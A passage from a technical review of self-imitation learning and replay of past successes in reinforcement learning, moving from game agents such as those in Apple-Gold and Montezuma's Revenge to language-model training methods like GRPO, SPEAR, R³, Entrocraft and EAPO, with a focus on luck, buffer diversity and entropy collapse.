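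The small reward would do no lasting harm if the agent had unlimited data. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, study a form of repeated cloning that weights each action by its average return:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s) = \frac{\pi_k(a|s)\,Q_k(s,a)}{V_k(s)}.$$

They proved that, with exact averages and under mild conditions, the policy's value converges to the best achievable with the actions available to the initial policy. In the corridor game, the first round lowers the probability of going right from 10 to 2.7 per cent, because going right earns an average of 0.5 coins, compared with 1.85 for the policy as a whole. But that round also eliminates the side-door moves, which earn nothing, so every later trip to the right collects all five coins. The odds of going right then grow by a factor of 2.5 per round, and after four more rounds the agent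 goes right more than half the time.

The outcome could be very different with batches of 50 episodes, because most such batches contain no five-coin episode. Fitting the policy fully to one of these batches would give going right a probability of zero, and no later round could raise it again.

*Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (Guo, Choi et al.) reports this kind of failure in a grid maze called Apple-Gold. Two apples are worth 1 point each and the gold is worth 10, but each step on rock subtracts 0.05. The best possible return is about 8.5. PPO with SIL quickly filled its buffer with apple-collecting episodes and settled on a return of 2. PPO with a novelty bonus averaged about 4 because it reached the gold only some of the time.

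### Adding a novelty bonus

An obvious remedy is to use a novelty bonus to find better episodes and imitation to repeat them. *Towards Improving Exploration in Self-Imitation Learning using Intrinsic Motivation* (Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser, 2022) tested this on four Minigrid tasks whose layouts vary between episodes. Two are chains of 7 and 12 rooms. The other two, KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze, also involve keys and locked doors.

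Their bonus, BeBold, rewards a move from a familiar state s to a less familiar state s′:

$$r = \max\left(\frac{1}{N(s')}-\frac{1}{N(s)},\,0\right),$$

where N counts visits during training. Moving from a state with 100 visits to one with four earns 0.24, and moving back earns nothing. Each state can earn the bonus only once per episode, so the agent can't profit from going back and forth.

The researchers combined BeBold with SIL and with another self-imitation method, RAPID. RAPID clones whole episodes and ranks them by their return plus small bonuses for visiting varied and rarely seen states. An episode that explores widely can therefore enter the buffer before the agent has found any reward.

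Over three runs per task, BeBold alone learned two of the four tasks and RAPID alone learned the two room chains, while SIL did poorly on all four. RAPID with BeBold did best overall and made progress even on the two tasks where BeBold alone had learned nothing. But SIL with BeBold did worse than BeBold alone. Whether self-imitation complements exploration evidently depends on what the agent imitates, although Oh and colleagues and *Match or Replay* both concluded that the two are complementary.

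A further experiment by Andres and colleagues weakens the case for imitation. When PPO collected 2,048 steps per update instead of 128, BeBold without imitation solved all four tasks and gave the best results on KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze. Imitation may therefore have helped in the 128-step runs partly by compensating for noisy PPO updates, the problem Beukman and colleagues identified in other tasks.

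*Combining Experience Replay with Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Sovrano, 2019) paired a novelty bonus with replay, using PPO's clipped loss for the replayed data. The agent stored short stretches of play that contained a reward, led to one, or might lead to new states, and it replayed the most novel of these most often. In Montezuma's Revenge, replaying one old batch for every two new ones worked better than the bonus alone, but replaying two old batches for every new one made exploration worse. Ranking the stored batches by novelty worked better than ranking by reward or by advantage.

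The combination was less successful elsewhere. In Solaris, where rewards are more frequent, replay without the novelty bonus did best. In Venture, only the agents with the bonus did reasonably well, and replay made learning somewhat faster. Sovrano concluded that combining a good exploration method with a good replay method doesn't always improve on either.

### Luck that looks like skill

In a random environment, an agent can get a high return from a bad decision. Suppose a gamble gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, while a safe action always gives 1. The gamble's average reward is only 0.5. A policy that chooses each action half the time averages 0.75, and 1,000 episodes typically include 25 winning gambles, 475 losing ones and 500 safe choices.

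The table shows what happens if the agent fits a new policy to these episodes under different rules. The return-minus-value row uses a value estimate of 0.75.

| Cloning rule | Probability of gambling | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes equally | 50% | 0.75 |
| Weight by return | 33% | 0.83 |
| Returns above 0.5 | 5% | 0.98 |
| Weight by return minus value, if positive | 65% | 0.68 |
| Returns above the 75th percentile | 100% | 0.50 |
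| Ten highest returns | 100% | 0.50 |

Under the two strictest rules, the policy imitates only the gambles that won, so it chooses the inferior action. Keeping only the highest returns worked in the three-armed bandit because each arm's reward never varied.

In this example, the ordinary policy gradient favours the safe action, so imitation creates a problem that PPO alone would not have. If the buffer holds only winning gambles and the cloning weight λ is 0.1, the policy gradient and the imitation term balance when the agent gambles 20 per cent of the time. If λ is 0.5 or above, the agent eventually gambles every time. A buffer that keeps the highest-return episodes will continue to hold only winning gambles, because no safe episode can displace one.

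*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that cloning avoids this error when every episode either succeeds or fails and the agent exactly clones all the successes of its current policy. Under those conditions, the success rate can't fall. The danger comes from turning a graded return into success or failure with a cut-off that doesn't match the objective.

Russo illustrates this with 100 arms whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. One arm gives close to 0.9 every time, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often give close to 0 or 1. Moderately high cut-offs select the good arm and improve the policy faster than weighting by return does. Very high cut-offs select the volatile arms and make the policy worse. In the gamble, likewise, a cut-off of 0.5 gives the best policy in the table, and any cut-off from 1 up to 10 gives the worst.

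A safer rule is to label each episode a success with probability equal to its return divided by the maximum possible return. In the example, all 25 wins would count as successes, along with about 50 of the 500 safe episodes. The new policy would gamble a third of the time, the same as with weighting by return, and repeating the procedure would halve the odds of gambling each round.

This rule can be very slow when actions have similar values. If two actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, one round of cloning from a uniform policy closes only 1 per cent of the gap to the best policy.

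### Averaging and critics

The agent can also detect luck by repeating the behaviour before storing it. The gamble still has a 9 per cent chance of averaging more than the safe action after ten fresh repeats, and about a 1 per cent chance after 100. Repeating takes many extra samples and requires the agent to return to the same situation, which is easy in many simulators but often impossible elsewhere.

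*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) instead averages over similar recorded episodes. Its method, ESPER, sorts episodes into groups that reflect the agent's choices but not the environment's random outcomes. To learn the groups, ESPER trains one network to predict the next state from the group label, and adjusts the grouping so that the label doesn't help with that prediction. A second objective keeps the label informative about the agent's actions. ESPER then replaces each episode's return with its group's average. If all the gambles fall into one group, each gets a value of about 0.5, including the wins.

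The experiments compared ESPER with Decision Transformer, a network that predicts which action to take to reach a requested return, and with CQL, which learns action values from recorded data. The best possible average return in both tasks below is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gambling task | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simplified 2048 puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

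In the game 2048, Decision Transformer did no better with all five million recorded frames than with 5 per cent of the recordings, so a larger buffer might not remove the bias. But these agents learned from fixed recordings, so the experiments don't show whether ESPER would help an agent that keeps adding to its buffer. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) also argues that ESPER's groups may still contain information about random outcomes that the agent can't reproduce.

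A critic can also average over outcomes, but the filter has to judge an action by that average. SIL uses one recorded return instead, so it accepts a gamble that happened to win. With an accurate critic, the Q-filter of Nair and colleagues would compare 0.5 for the gamble with 1 for the safe action and reject the gamble. However, it can also reject the first step of a better plan, as in the corridor game. CQL's results suggest that learned values are enough in a simple gamble but less reliable in a longer game.

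### A buffer of near copies

Even without luck, a buffer can fill with versions of one solution. Andres and colleagues saw this when they limited ObstructedMaze to ten layouts. After 20,000 episodes, the buffer contained only episodes from the easiest layout, which takes 13 steps to solve, compared with an average of 18 across the ten layouts.

This happens because ranking solutions by return favours easy layouts over better play. A solution in t steps earns 1 − 0.9t/576, so a wasteful 17-step solution to the easiest layout earns 0.973, while a perfect solution to a layout that needs 18 steps earns 0.972.

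In *Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies*, Gangwani, Liu and Peng tried to prevent narrowing by training several agents to behave differently from one another. Each agent keeps its ten best episodes and learns a bonus, much like GASIL's, for behaviour that is more common in those episodes than in its current policy. The method derives this bonus from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. The bonus has 80 per cent of the weight in the policy gradient, and the environment's reward has the rest.

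The bonus was useful even with a single agent. When the environment gave its reward only at the end of an episode, the method scored 2,996 on Walker and 3,602 on Humanoid, compared with 252 and 532 for PPO. SIL added almost nothing to PPO on these tasks. But better credit assignment didn't solve deceptive rewards. In a maze with a nearby region worth 1 point per step and a region behind a wall worth 10, eight separate self-imitating agents got stuck at the nearby region. Separate PPO agents behaved similarly, so imitation didn't cause this trap, but it didn't help the agents escape.

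To keep the agents apart, Gangwani and colleagues used Stein variational policy gradient. It changes the parameters of agent i in the direction

$$\Delta\theta_i=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\left[k(\theta_j,\theta_i)\nabla_{\theta_j}J(\theta_j)+\alpha\nabla_{\theta_j}k(\theta_j,\theta_i)\right].$$

Here n is the number of agents, J(θ_j) is agent j's objective, including imitation, and k measures how similar two agents' behaviour is. The first term lets an agent learn from the gradients of similar agents. The second term pushes agents apart, with strength set by α. Similarity depends on which states the agents visit and which actions they take there, so two networks with different parameters but the same behaviour still repel each other.

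With this repulsion, several of the eight agents reached the 10-point region. The ensemble also did better than separate self-imitating agents on versions of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant that reward forward movement only beyond a certain distance. In Hopper, the separate agents' buffers contained only episodes of standing or leaning, which earned a bonus for not falling over. The researchers ran each comparison three times and reported the best of the eight agents. The results therefore show that the ensemble can find a good policy, but not that most of its members do.

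DTSIL, a method by Guo, Choi and colleagues, preserves variety inside one agent's memory by storing the best trajectory that ends in each region the agent has reached. A partial trip down the right corridor would therefore stay in memory even if it collected no coins, because a two-coin trip down the left corridor ends in a different region. When exploring, the agent chooses one of these regions with probability proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times it has visited that region. It is therefore 50 times as likely to choose a region it has visited four times as one it has visited 10,000 times.

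The agent earns an extra reward of 0.1 for reaching the trajectory's states in roughly the right order, so it can take different actions on the way to the chosen end point, where it starts exploring. In Apple-Gold, this method achieved the near-optimal return of 8.5. With an added novelty bonus, it scored 22,616 in Montezuma's Revenge and 12,446 in Pitfall, compared with 12,338 and 0 for PPO with a similar bonus. The difference was smaller in Venture, where rewards are easier to find, with 2,011 for this method and 1,817 for PPO.

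In these Atari experiments, both agents could read the character's location from the game's memory, which makes it much easier to recognise new regions. DTSIL also scored over 20,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge with a learned representation of location. It coped with random starting positions and with games that sometimes repeat the previous action. Guo and colleagues did not address random rewards, so these results don't show that a diverse memory keeps an agent from imitating trajectories that were rewarded by chance.

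Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Policies with Soft Self-Generated Guidance*, use past trajectories even more loosely. Their method, POSE, trains a team of agents, each with its own memory, which can include mediocre trajectories and ones that never reached a goal. POSE compares the positions visited in a new episode with those in the stored trajectories, using a statistical distance, maximum mean discrepancy. It penalises the episode only if it is farther than a set distance from every stored one, and the penalty grows with the distance. A separate update increases the distance between the different agents' trajectories.

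The distance limit assumes that better trajectories lie near the stored ones. This is reasonable for extending an unfinished route, but in the corridor game the five coins are far from the left-hand route, so an agent would have to rely on the team's diversity to find the right-hand one.

In a grid maze with an apple worth 2 and a treasure worth 10, PPO with SIL converged on collecting the apple, while POSE learned to reach the treasure. PPO with a novelty bonus also reached the treasure, but less consistently. In a maze for a simulated swimmer, the nearer goal gave a reward of 200 and the better one gave 500. PPO and PPO with SIL often converged on the smaller reward, while POSE learned to reach the larger one. Distributed PPO, which uses several agents without a success buffer, could also learn the better route, though more slowly. POSE combines stored trajectories with a diverse team of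 agents, so these comparisons don't show how much the stored trajectories contributed.

Variety can also cause problems when one network learns several tasks. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) analyses methods that relabel each episode with whatever goal it reached and then train the network to imitate it. This mixes actions that the agent took while pursuing different goals. In a simple example with two tasks, one round of this lowered the reward by 13 per cent, and the paper proves that in some problems performance keeps falling with each round.

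### When to strengthen imitation and when to fade it

Oh and colleagues had to weaken imitation in games such as Star Gunner. They suggested that exploitation may matter more at some stages of learning and exploration at others.

Andres and colleagues found that a schedule can also arise by accident. RAPID clones stored episodes whenever an episode ends, so it clones more often as the agent learns to finish faster. In KeyCorridor, an episode lasts 480 steps when the agent fails but about 37 when it plays well. The number of cloning rounds per four PPO updates therefore rises from 1 to about 13.

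They then tried fixed ratios. In the room chains, frequent cloning helped, and the agent could fail on the 12-room task with only one round of cloning for every ten PPO updates. In KeyCorridor, one round for every four updates worked much better than one for every update. A likely reason is that every room chain requires the same skill, finding and opening the next door. In KeyCorridor, the positions and colours of keys and doors change, so copying old episodes can teach patterns that don't carry over. These tests compared constant ratios with one that rises automatically, but did not try reducing cloning on a planned schedule.

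Other methods gradually reduce exploration but keep the imitation. DTSIL gradually shifts from choosing rarely visited regions toward choosing the highest-scoring trajectories. Gangwani and colleagues hold the imitation weight constant but reduce the repulsion between agents. DAPG instead reduces the imitation weight over time, but its demonstrations never change. A buffer of the agent's own successes can keep improving, so there is less reason to reduce its influence on a fixed schedule.

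The effect of cloning could also guide the schedule. Russo proved that, when an agent clones all its current successes, the chi-squared divergence between the new and old policies at each state equals the predicted relative improvement there. This divergence is the average squared relative change in the action probabilities. In the gambling example with return-based labels, it is 0.11 in the first round, when the average return rises from 0.75 to 0.83, and 0.08 in the second. A value close to zero would mean that further cloning can achieve little. Russo leaves open how well this measure works in large-scale training. The measure also doesn't apply to cloning from a buffer of the highest returns, where a large policy change may reflect only luck.

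## Does replaying successes help when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text written so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is a complete answer. When the model is trained on mathematics, a checking program usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. On hard questions this reward is as sparse as in Montezuma's Revenge, but the language model starts out far more capable than an untrained game-playing policy.

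### Groups of answers with no gradient

GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, replaces PPO's critic with a comparison between answers. The model writes G answers to the same prompt, and every token of answer i gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

The rest is essentially PPO's clipped objective, often with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes no gradient. A model that solves a question 1 per cent of the time gets all eight answers wrong in 92 per cent of its groups.

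Adding a stored correct answer to a group of eight failures restores the gradient, because the correct answer gets an advantage of 2.83 and each failure gets −0.35. As with other stored successes, importance weights would leave it with little influence if the model has since become unlikely to produce that wording.

### Entropy collapse and its exceptions

Language models trained this way often lose entropy early. In runs with nothing to preserve entropy, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that the score R and the entropy H followed a simple curve,

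$$R = -a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where a and b are fitted constants. On this curve, every gain in score costs entropy, and the score can't rise above b − a, its value when the entropy reaches zero.

More recent work suggests that the curve describes particular training methods and not a general limit. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, proved that for small updates, reinforcing a sampled token k lowers entropy whenever

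$$p_k > \prod_{i\ne k} p_i^{-\delta p_i/\delta p_k},$$

where p is a token's probability and δp its change in the update. With only two possible tokens, the right-hand side is the other token's probability. Reinforcing a token with probability 0.9 therefore lowers entropy, while reinforcing one with probability 0.1 raises it. Penalising a token has the opposite effect.

Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters, assigned its sampled answers a high enough probability on average to meet this condition. It also assigned higher probability to correct answers than to wrong ones, so reinforcing correct answers reduced entropy more than penalising wrong ones increased it. This explains why entropy falls under GRPO even though the advantages in each group sum to zero.

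The theorem implies that replaying an answer to which the model already gives high probability should reduce entropy further, while replaying one whose probability has fallen close to zero should raise entropy at first. Cloning the best arm in the three-armed bandit also raised entropy at first.

Li, Wang and colleagues used the theorem to build a controller called Entrocraft. When entropy falls below a target range, Entrocraft removes the answers with positive advantages from the update, which are the answers a success buffer would keep. When entropy is too high, it removes the answers with negative advantages.

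They used the controller to compare entropy schedules. A fixed target of 0.5 became unstable after about 200,000 training samples, probably because wrong answers had become too scarce to push entropy back up. Steadily lowering the target range from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2 worked best. The table shows average percentage accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, after different amounts of training. Clip-Higher raises PPO's upper clipping limit, and Clip-Cov excludes some of the tokens that reduce entropy most.

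| Method | 100,000 samples | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 9.9 | 10.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 9.6 | 12.3 | 12.8 | 13.6 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 10.9 | 12.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| GRPO with Entrocraft | 13.1 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 16.2 |

Entropy also fell under the best schedule, but more slowly, so a model's score depends on how its entropy falls during training. An ordinary entropy bonus didn't help in the shorter runs. GRPO averaged 47.2 per cent on three mathematics benchmarks without the bonus, 47.0 with it and 53.5 with Entrocraft.

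### Agents whose entropy rises again

Entropy changes differently when a language model acts over many turns. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained models on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They used GRPO and GiGPO, a variant that also estimates advantages for individual steps. Entropy fell while the models learned the required format for actions, then rose sharply, fell and rose again.

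They trace the rises to the similarity between successful and failed episodes. Let c_j be the average inner product between the gradient for episode j and the gradients for all episodes in its group. The average log-probability of the group then changes at a rate proportional to

$$\sum_j \hat A_j c_j.$$

Suppose two successes each have an advantage of +1 and c = 0.2, and two failures each have an advantage of −1 and c = 0.5. The products of advantage and c sum to −0.6, so the average log-probability falls, and the successes can become less likely along with the failures. The policy then spreads probability over other text, so its episodes become more varied and interfere with one another less. Learning recovers until the episodes become similar again.

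When entropy rose, the models repeated sentences and chose product features that didn't appear on the web page, so high entropy was not a sign of useful exploration here. Adding a loss that separates the internal representations of successes and failures raised the WebShop success rate of Qwen2.5-7B by 3.1 percentage points. On a Llama model whose success rate had collapsed to zero under GRPO, the added loss raised it to 79.7 per cent.

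Tai and colleagues, whose research agent Long-MDR counts falling entropy as collapse only if reward has also stalled, turn that definition into an automatic test. With entropy H and answer score a averaged over a window of w updates, the alarm requires both

$$\bar H_{u-w}-\bar H_u\ge\delta_H \quad\text{and}\quad |\bar a_u-\bar a_{u-w}|\le\delta_a$$

for several checks in a row. The score excludes the bonuses and penalties for behaviour that also enter the reward, since these could hide a plateau. When the alarm goes off, training returns to a checkpoint from before the collapse and continues with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

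In a run with a 9-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs, the restarted branch reached higher validation scores than the original. But this is a single run, and the restart changed the learning rate as well as the bonus, so the result doesn't show that restored exploration caused the gain. Such evidence is limited partly because testing is slow. Collecting the data for one update took 25 minutes on average after the first five steps.

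### SPEAR: replay that starts gently

*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* introduces SPEAR, a method meant to prevent the entropy collapse that plain self-imitation caused in a model learning to use a code interpreter. SPEAR adds a replay term to GRPO's objective and increases its weight during training. It also leaves out some of the tokens whose log-probabilities are most strongly tied to the advantage, since these contribute most to overconfidence.

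The buffer stores episodes with positive advantages. Before reusing one, SPEAR recalculates its advantage as

$$\tilde A = R - P_{50},$$

where P₅₀ is the median of recent group averages, and skips the episode if the result isn't positive. A success with reward 1 has an advantage of 0.75 when the median is 0.25, and only 0.1 when the median has risen to 0.9. This works much like the critic in Self-Imitation Learning, but a single median covers different tasks. A rare success on a hard task therefore loses influence as the model improves on easier ones, even if it still fails the hard task almost every time.

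Replay can't help until there are successes to store, so SPEAR also rewards tool use early in training. Without that reward, the model wrote faulty code, received error messages and went back to reasoning in text. With a constant reward, it kept calling tools until it ran out of room to give its answer. SPEAR therefore gradually reduces the reward during training.

The next table gives WebShop success rates in per cent.

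| Model and method | No replay | Self-imitation | Self-imitation and tool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 56.8 | 74.2 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GiGPO | 67.4 | 79.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 66.1 | 83.4 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO | 75.2 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

Self-imitation produced most of the gain in every row, and in the last row the tool reward made the result worse. But plain GRPO is a weak baseline. The researchers also built a stronger one, Dr.BoT, from recent improvements to GRPO, some of them meant to keep exploration diverse. Adding SPEAR to Dr.BoT raised the 7B model's score from 80.5 to 84.8 per cent and the 1.5B model's from 62.9 to 76.8 per cent, so replay added much more to the weaker model.

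Mathematics results were less consistent. Qwen2.5-32B, using a code interpreter, scored 54.0 per cent on the 2025 AIME when trained with Dr.BoT, 56.9 with self-imitation added and 60.1 with the tool reward added as well. On the 2024 AIME, the scores were 64.7, 63.8 and 66.3. Self-imitation alone slightly lowered the 2024 score and raised the 2025 score in all four combinations of model and context length. Each exam has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points, more than several of these differences. The full method adds an estimated 10 to 25 per cent to the computation, though each training iteration took about as long as it did without the additions.

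### R³: replay for uniform groups

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *R3*, use replay to fix groups in which every answer receives the same reward. (Their method, R³, is unrelated to the R3 that replays successes in Minigrid.) DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, discards such groups. R³ instead looks up earlier answers to the same question. It adds stored correct answers if every new answer is wrong, and stored failures if every new answer is correct.

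Adding failures is riskier. One stored failure among eight correct answers gets an advantage of −2.83, so the update pushes hard against a mistake that the model may no longer make. Le Roux and colleagues reduced the weight of old failures for this reason. R³ has a scaling factor to limit the effect of old data, but as written, the factor divides every advantage in the mixed group, including those of the new answers.

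Two other components of R³ deal with questions that have no stored success. For questions the model has mostly failed, R³ puts an earlier wrong answer in the prompt and asks the model to learn from the mistake. For answers cut off at the length limit, it gives partial rewards based on entropy. An answer ranks higher if its most uncertain tokens have very high entropy but its average entropy is low, whether or not its reasoning is correct.

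Jiang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 40,000 mathematics problems, and its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 47.8 to 60.6 per cent. Removing replay reduced the final average the most, to 54.1, compared with 54.9 without the entropy ranking and 57.4 without the reflection prompts. The version without replay also did worse than DeepScaleR (56.2), an earlier model trained from the same network on the same problems.

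The paper describes these results as state of the art, but its comparison includes a stronger model of the same size, JustRL. JustRL scored 53.5 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.5 for R³, and averaged 62.8 over the five benchmarks, though its AIME answers were about a fifth longer than R³'s. The paper gives no GPU hours, so the benefit of replay per unit of computation is unknown.

R³'s entropy rose in the middle of training and then fell, while GRPO's and DAPO's fell quickly, so replay evidently doesn't have to cause an entropy collapse. However, Jiang and colleagues credit the entropy ranking for this difference, so their curves don't show the effect of replay alone.

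### What else a buffer can hold

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes several other methods, which differ in which successes they reuse and when. RLEP mixes checked successes from earlier training runs into every update. ARPO, for agents that operate graphical interfaces, adds a stored success only when every attempt in a group has failed. LUFFY uses answers from stronger models, which makes it closer to learning from demonstrations than to self-imitation. Unlike RLEP and ARPO, it can supply a success on questions the model has never solved.

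*DyJR* (2026) uses recent successes as a reference for the policy to stay near. It stores successful answers in a buffer, along with the probabilities the model gave them at the time, and discourages the model from moving away from them, but does not reward them again. Early in training, when entropy tends to fall, it adds answers to the buffer at a high rate, and later at a lower one. It removes the oldest entries first, which keeps the reference close to the current policy but eventually discards rare early successes.

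*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports that training can also erase some of the original model's valid ways of solving a problem, even though they earn the same reward as those that survive. Its method collects varied correct answers from the original model and replays them selectively. Because these answers come from before the policy narrowed, the method avoids one cause of the near copies that filled the buffer in Andres and colleagues' ObstructedMaze experiment.

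*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) introduces ReMind, a method that revisits questions instead of answers. Many training schemes skip a question once the model solves it every time, because its group of answers then provides no gradient, but the model can later forget how to solve it. ReMind returns to mastered questions and gives priority to those where performance has slipped.

A replay buffer isn't always necessary. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. In each round, they sampled eight proofs for each of 3,323 problems. One of their training rules trained the model to imitate the new correct proofs for problems it solved at most half the time. This rule outperformed CISPO, a group-based method under which the model's entropy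 collapsed.

Training only on successes therefore doesn't always end in collapse. The restriction to hard problems may explain this, because successes there are less likely and reinforcing them should reduce entropy less. But cloning still left 1,346 problems unsolved after four million attempts. A version that also generated easier practice problems solved almost 10 per cent of these after eight million attempts.

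### How often do surprising successes recur?

In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can repeat their lucky answers. They took correct and incorrect answers to 20 moderately hard problems and found 32-token stretches where the model had been especially certain or uncertain. They then had the model write 64 new continuations from just before each stretch.

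When Qwen3-4B-Base restarted a correct answer from an uncertain point, it succeeded again 39 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent from a confident point. When it restarted an incorrect answer, it succeeded 16 per cent of the time from an uncertain point and 7 per cent from a confident one. The model is therefore less likely to repeat a success that depends on an uncertain choice, and it tends to repeat mistakes it made confidently.

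Their method, EAPO, changes how GRPO divides an answer's advantage among its tokens. If h is a token's entropy rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, its weight is

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\kappa\,\text{sign}(\hat A)\,h_t}}{\text{mean}_u\,e^{\kappa\,\text{sign}(\hat A)\,h_u}}.$$

With κ = log 4, the most uncertain token in a correct answer can get up to four times the weight of the most certain one, and the reverse holds in a wrong answer. The average weight stays at 1.

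After training, Yeo and colleagues checked how often each model reused the strategies from the original model's uncertain successes and confident failures. They used language models to identify the strategies in answers to 123 competition problems.

| Training method | Uncertain successes repeated | Confident failures repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.3% | 34.0% |
| GRPO with an entropy term in the advantage | 37.3% | 33.9% |
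| EAPO | 38.8% | 23.6% |

Surprising successes were only slightly more common with EAPO than with GRPO, but confident failures were almost a third less common. The comparison doesn't include the original model's rates, so it doesn't show whether GRPO training made the model forget its early successes or failed to strengthen them.

Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 24.5 per cent with GRPO and 31.0 per cent with EAPO. Changing only the weights in successes gave 26.7 per cent, and changing only those in failures gave 26.1, so the two changes together improved accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains. The improvement was smaller, from 70.4 to 72.4 per cent, for a version of the model already trained extensively in reasoning. EAPO also ended with lower average entropy than two methods that reward or favour uncertainty more directly, yet it found a wider range of correct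 strategies.

### Replay or entropy control?

The evidence doesn't yet show which is better. Li, Wang and colleagues compared Entrocraft only with other ways of controlling entropy, and Yeo and colleagues did not include a replay method. Both studies also used different models, training data and benchmarks from those used to test SPEAR and R³. The table lists the most informative comparison for each method.

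| Method | Model and tasks | Comparison | Average or success rate | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEAR | Qwen2.5-1.5B, WebShop | Dr.BoT, without and with SPEAR | 62.9% → 76.8% | 10–25% more computation in theory |
| SPEAR | Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | Dr.BoT, without and with SPEAR | 80.5% → 84.8% | 10–25% more computation in theory |
| R³ | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, five mathematics benchmarks | R³, without and with replay | 54.1% → 60.6% | Not reported |
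| Entrocraft | Qwen3-4B-Base, three mathematics benchmarks | GRPO, without and with Entrocraft | 47.2% → 53.5% | Similar to GRPO or lower |
| EAPO | Qwen3-4B-Base, six mathematics benchmarks | GRPO and EAPO | 24.5% → 31.0% | One H200 GPU, little more than GRPO |

The SPEAR experiments come closest to a direct test, because Dr.BoT already includes measures to keep exploration diverse. Replay still improved on it, so replay and those measures seem to complement each other. But SPEAR's gains also include the effect of the tool reward. For mathematics without tools, Entrocraft and EAPO show that a model can improve substantially without storing any answers.

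Replay and entropy control also address different failures. Entrocraft can keep a model's choices varied, but it can't restore the gradient when all eight answers to a question are wrong, whereas a stored success can. But replay may worsen a collapse if the buffer contains mostly answers the model already favours. A fair experiment would train the same model with neither method, with each one and with both, using the same number of sampled tokens each time.

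### Which lessons from games carry over?

Several problems with replaying successes that were seen in earlier agents also arise with language models. Strong early imitation can make a language model keep repeating its first crude successes, just as SIL agents got stuck on apples or an easy treasure. SPEAR reduces this risk by introducing imitation gradually. Replay also can't help when the buffer is empty, whether the task is a Lean problem or the game Venture, and in both cases progress required a separate source of new behaviour.

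Language models can return to a promising state more easily than game agents, because they can restart from any point in a stored answer, whereas a game agent may have to replay a long series of moves. Yeo and colleagues' test relies on such restarts, and it could also show whether a success is repeatable before it enters a buffer.

A mathematics checker always gives the same answer the same reward, so a stored success can't come from a lucky outcome of the kind that misled SIL. The answer can still be right for the wrong reason, as with some of the programs that Liang and colleagues stored. Lean removes most of that risk by checking the whole proof. Lucky outcomes are a problem again for agents that use unreliable tools, since an attempt may succeed because a search engine happened to work that day. The SPEAR paper acknowledges this limitation and suggests scoring individual steps, but replay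 would then depend on the accuracy of those scores.
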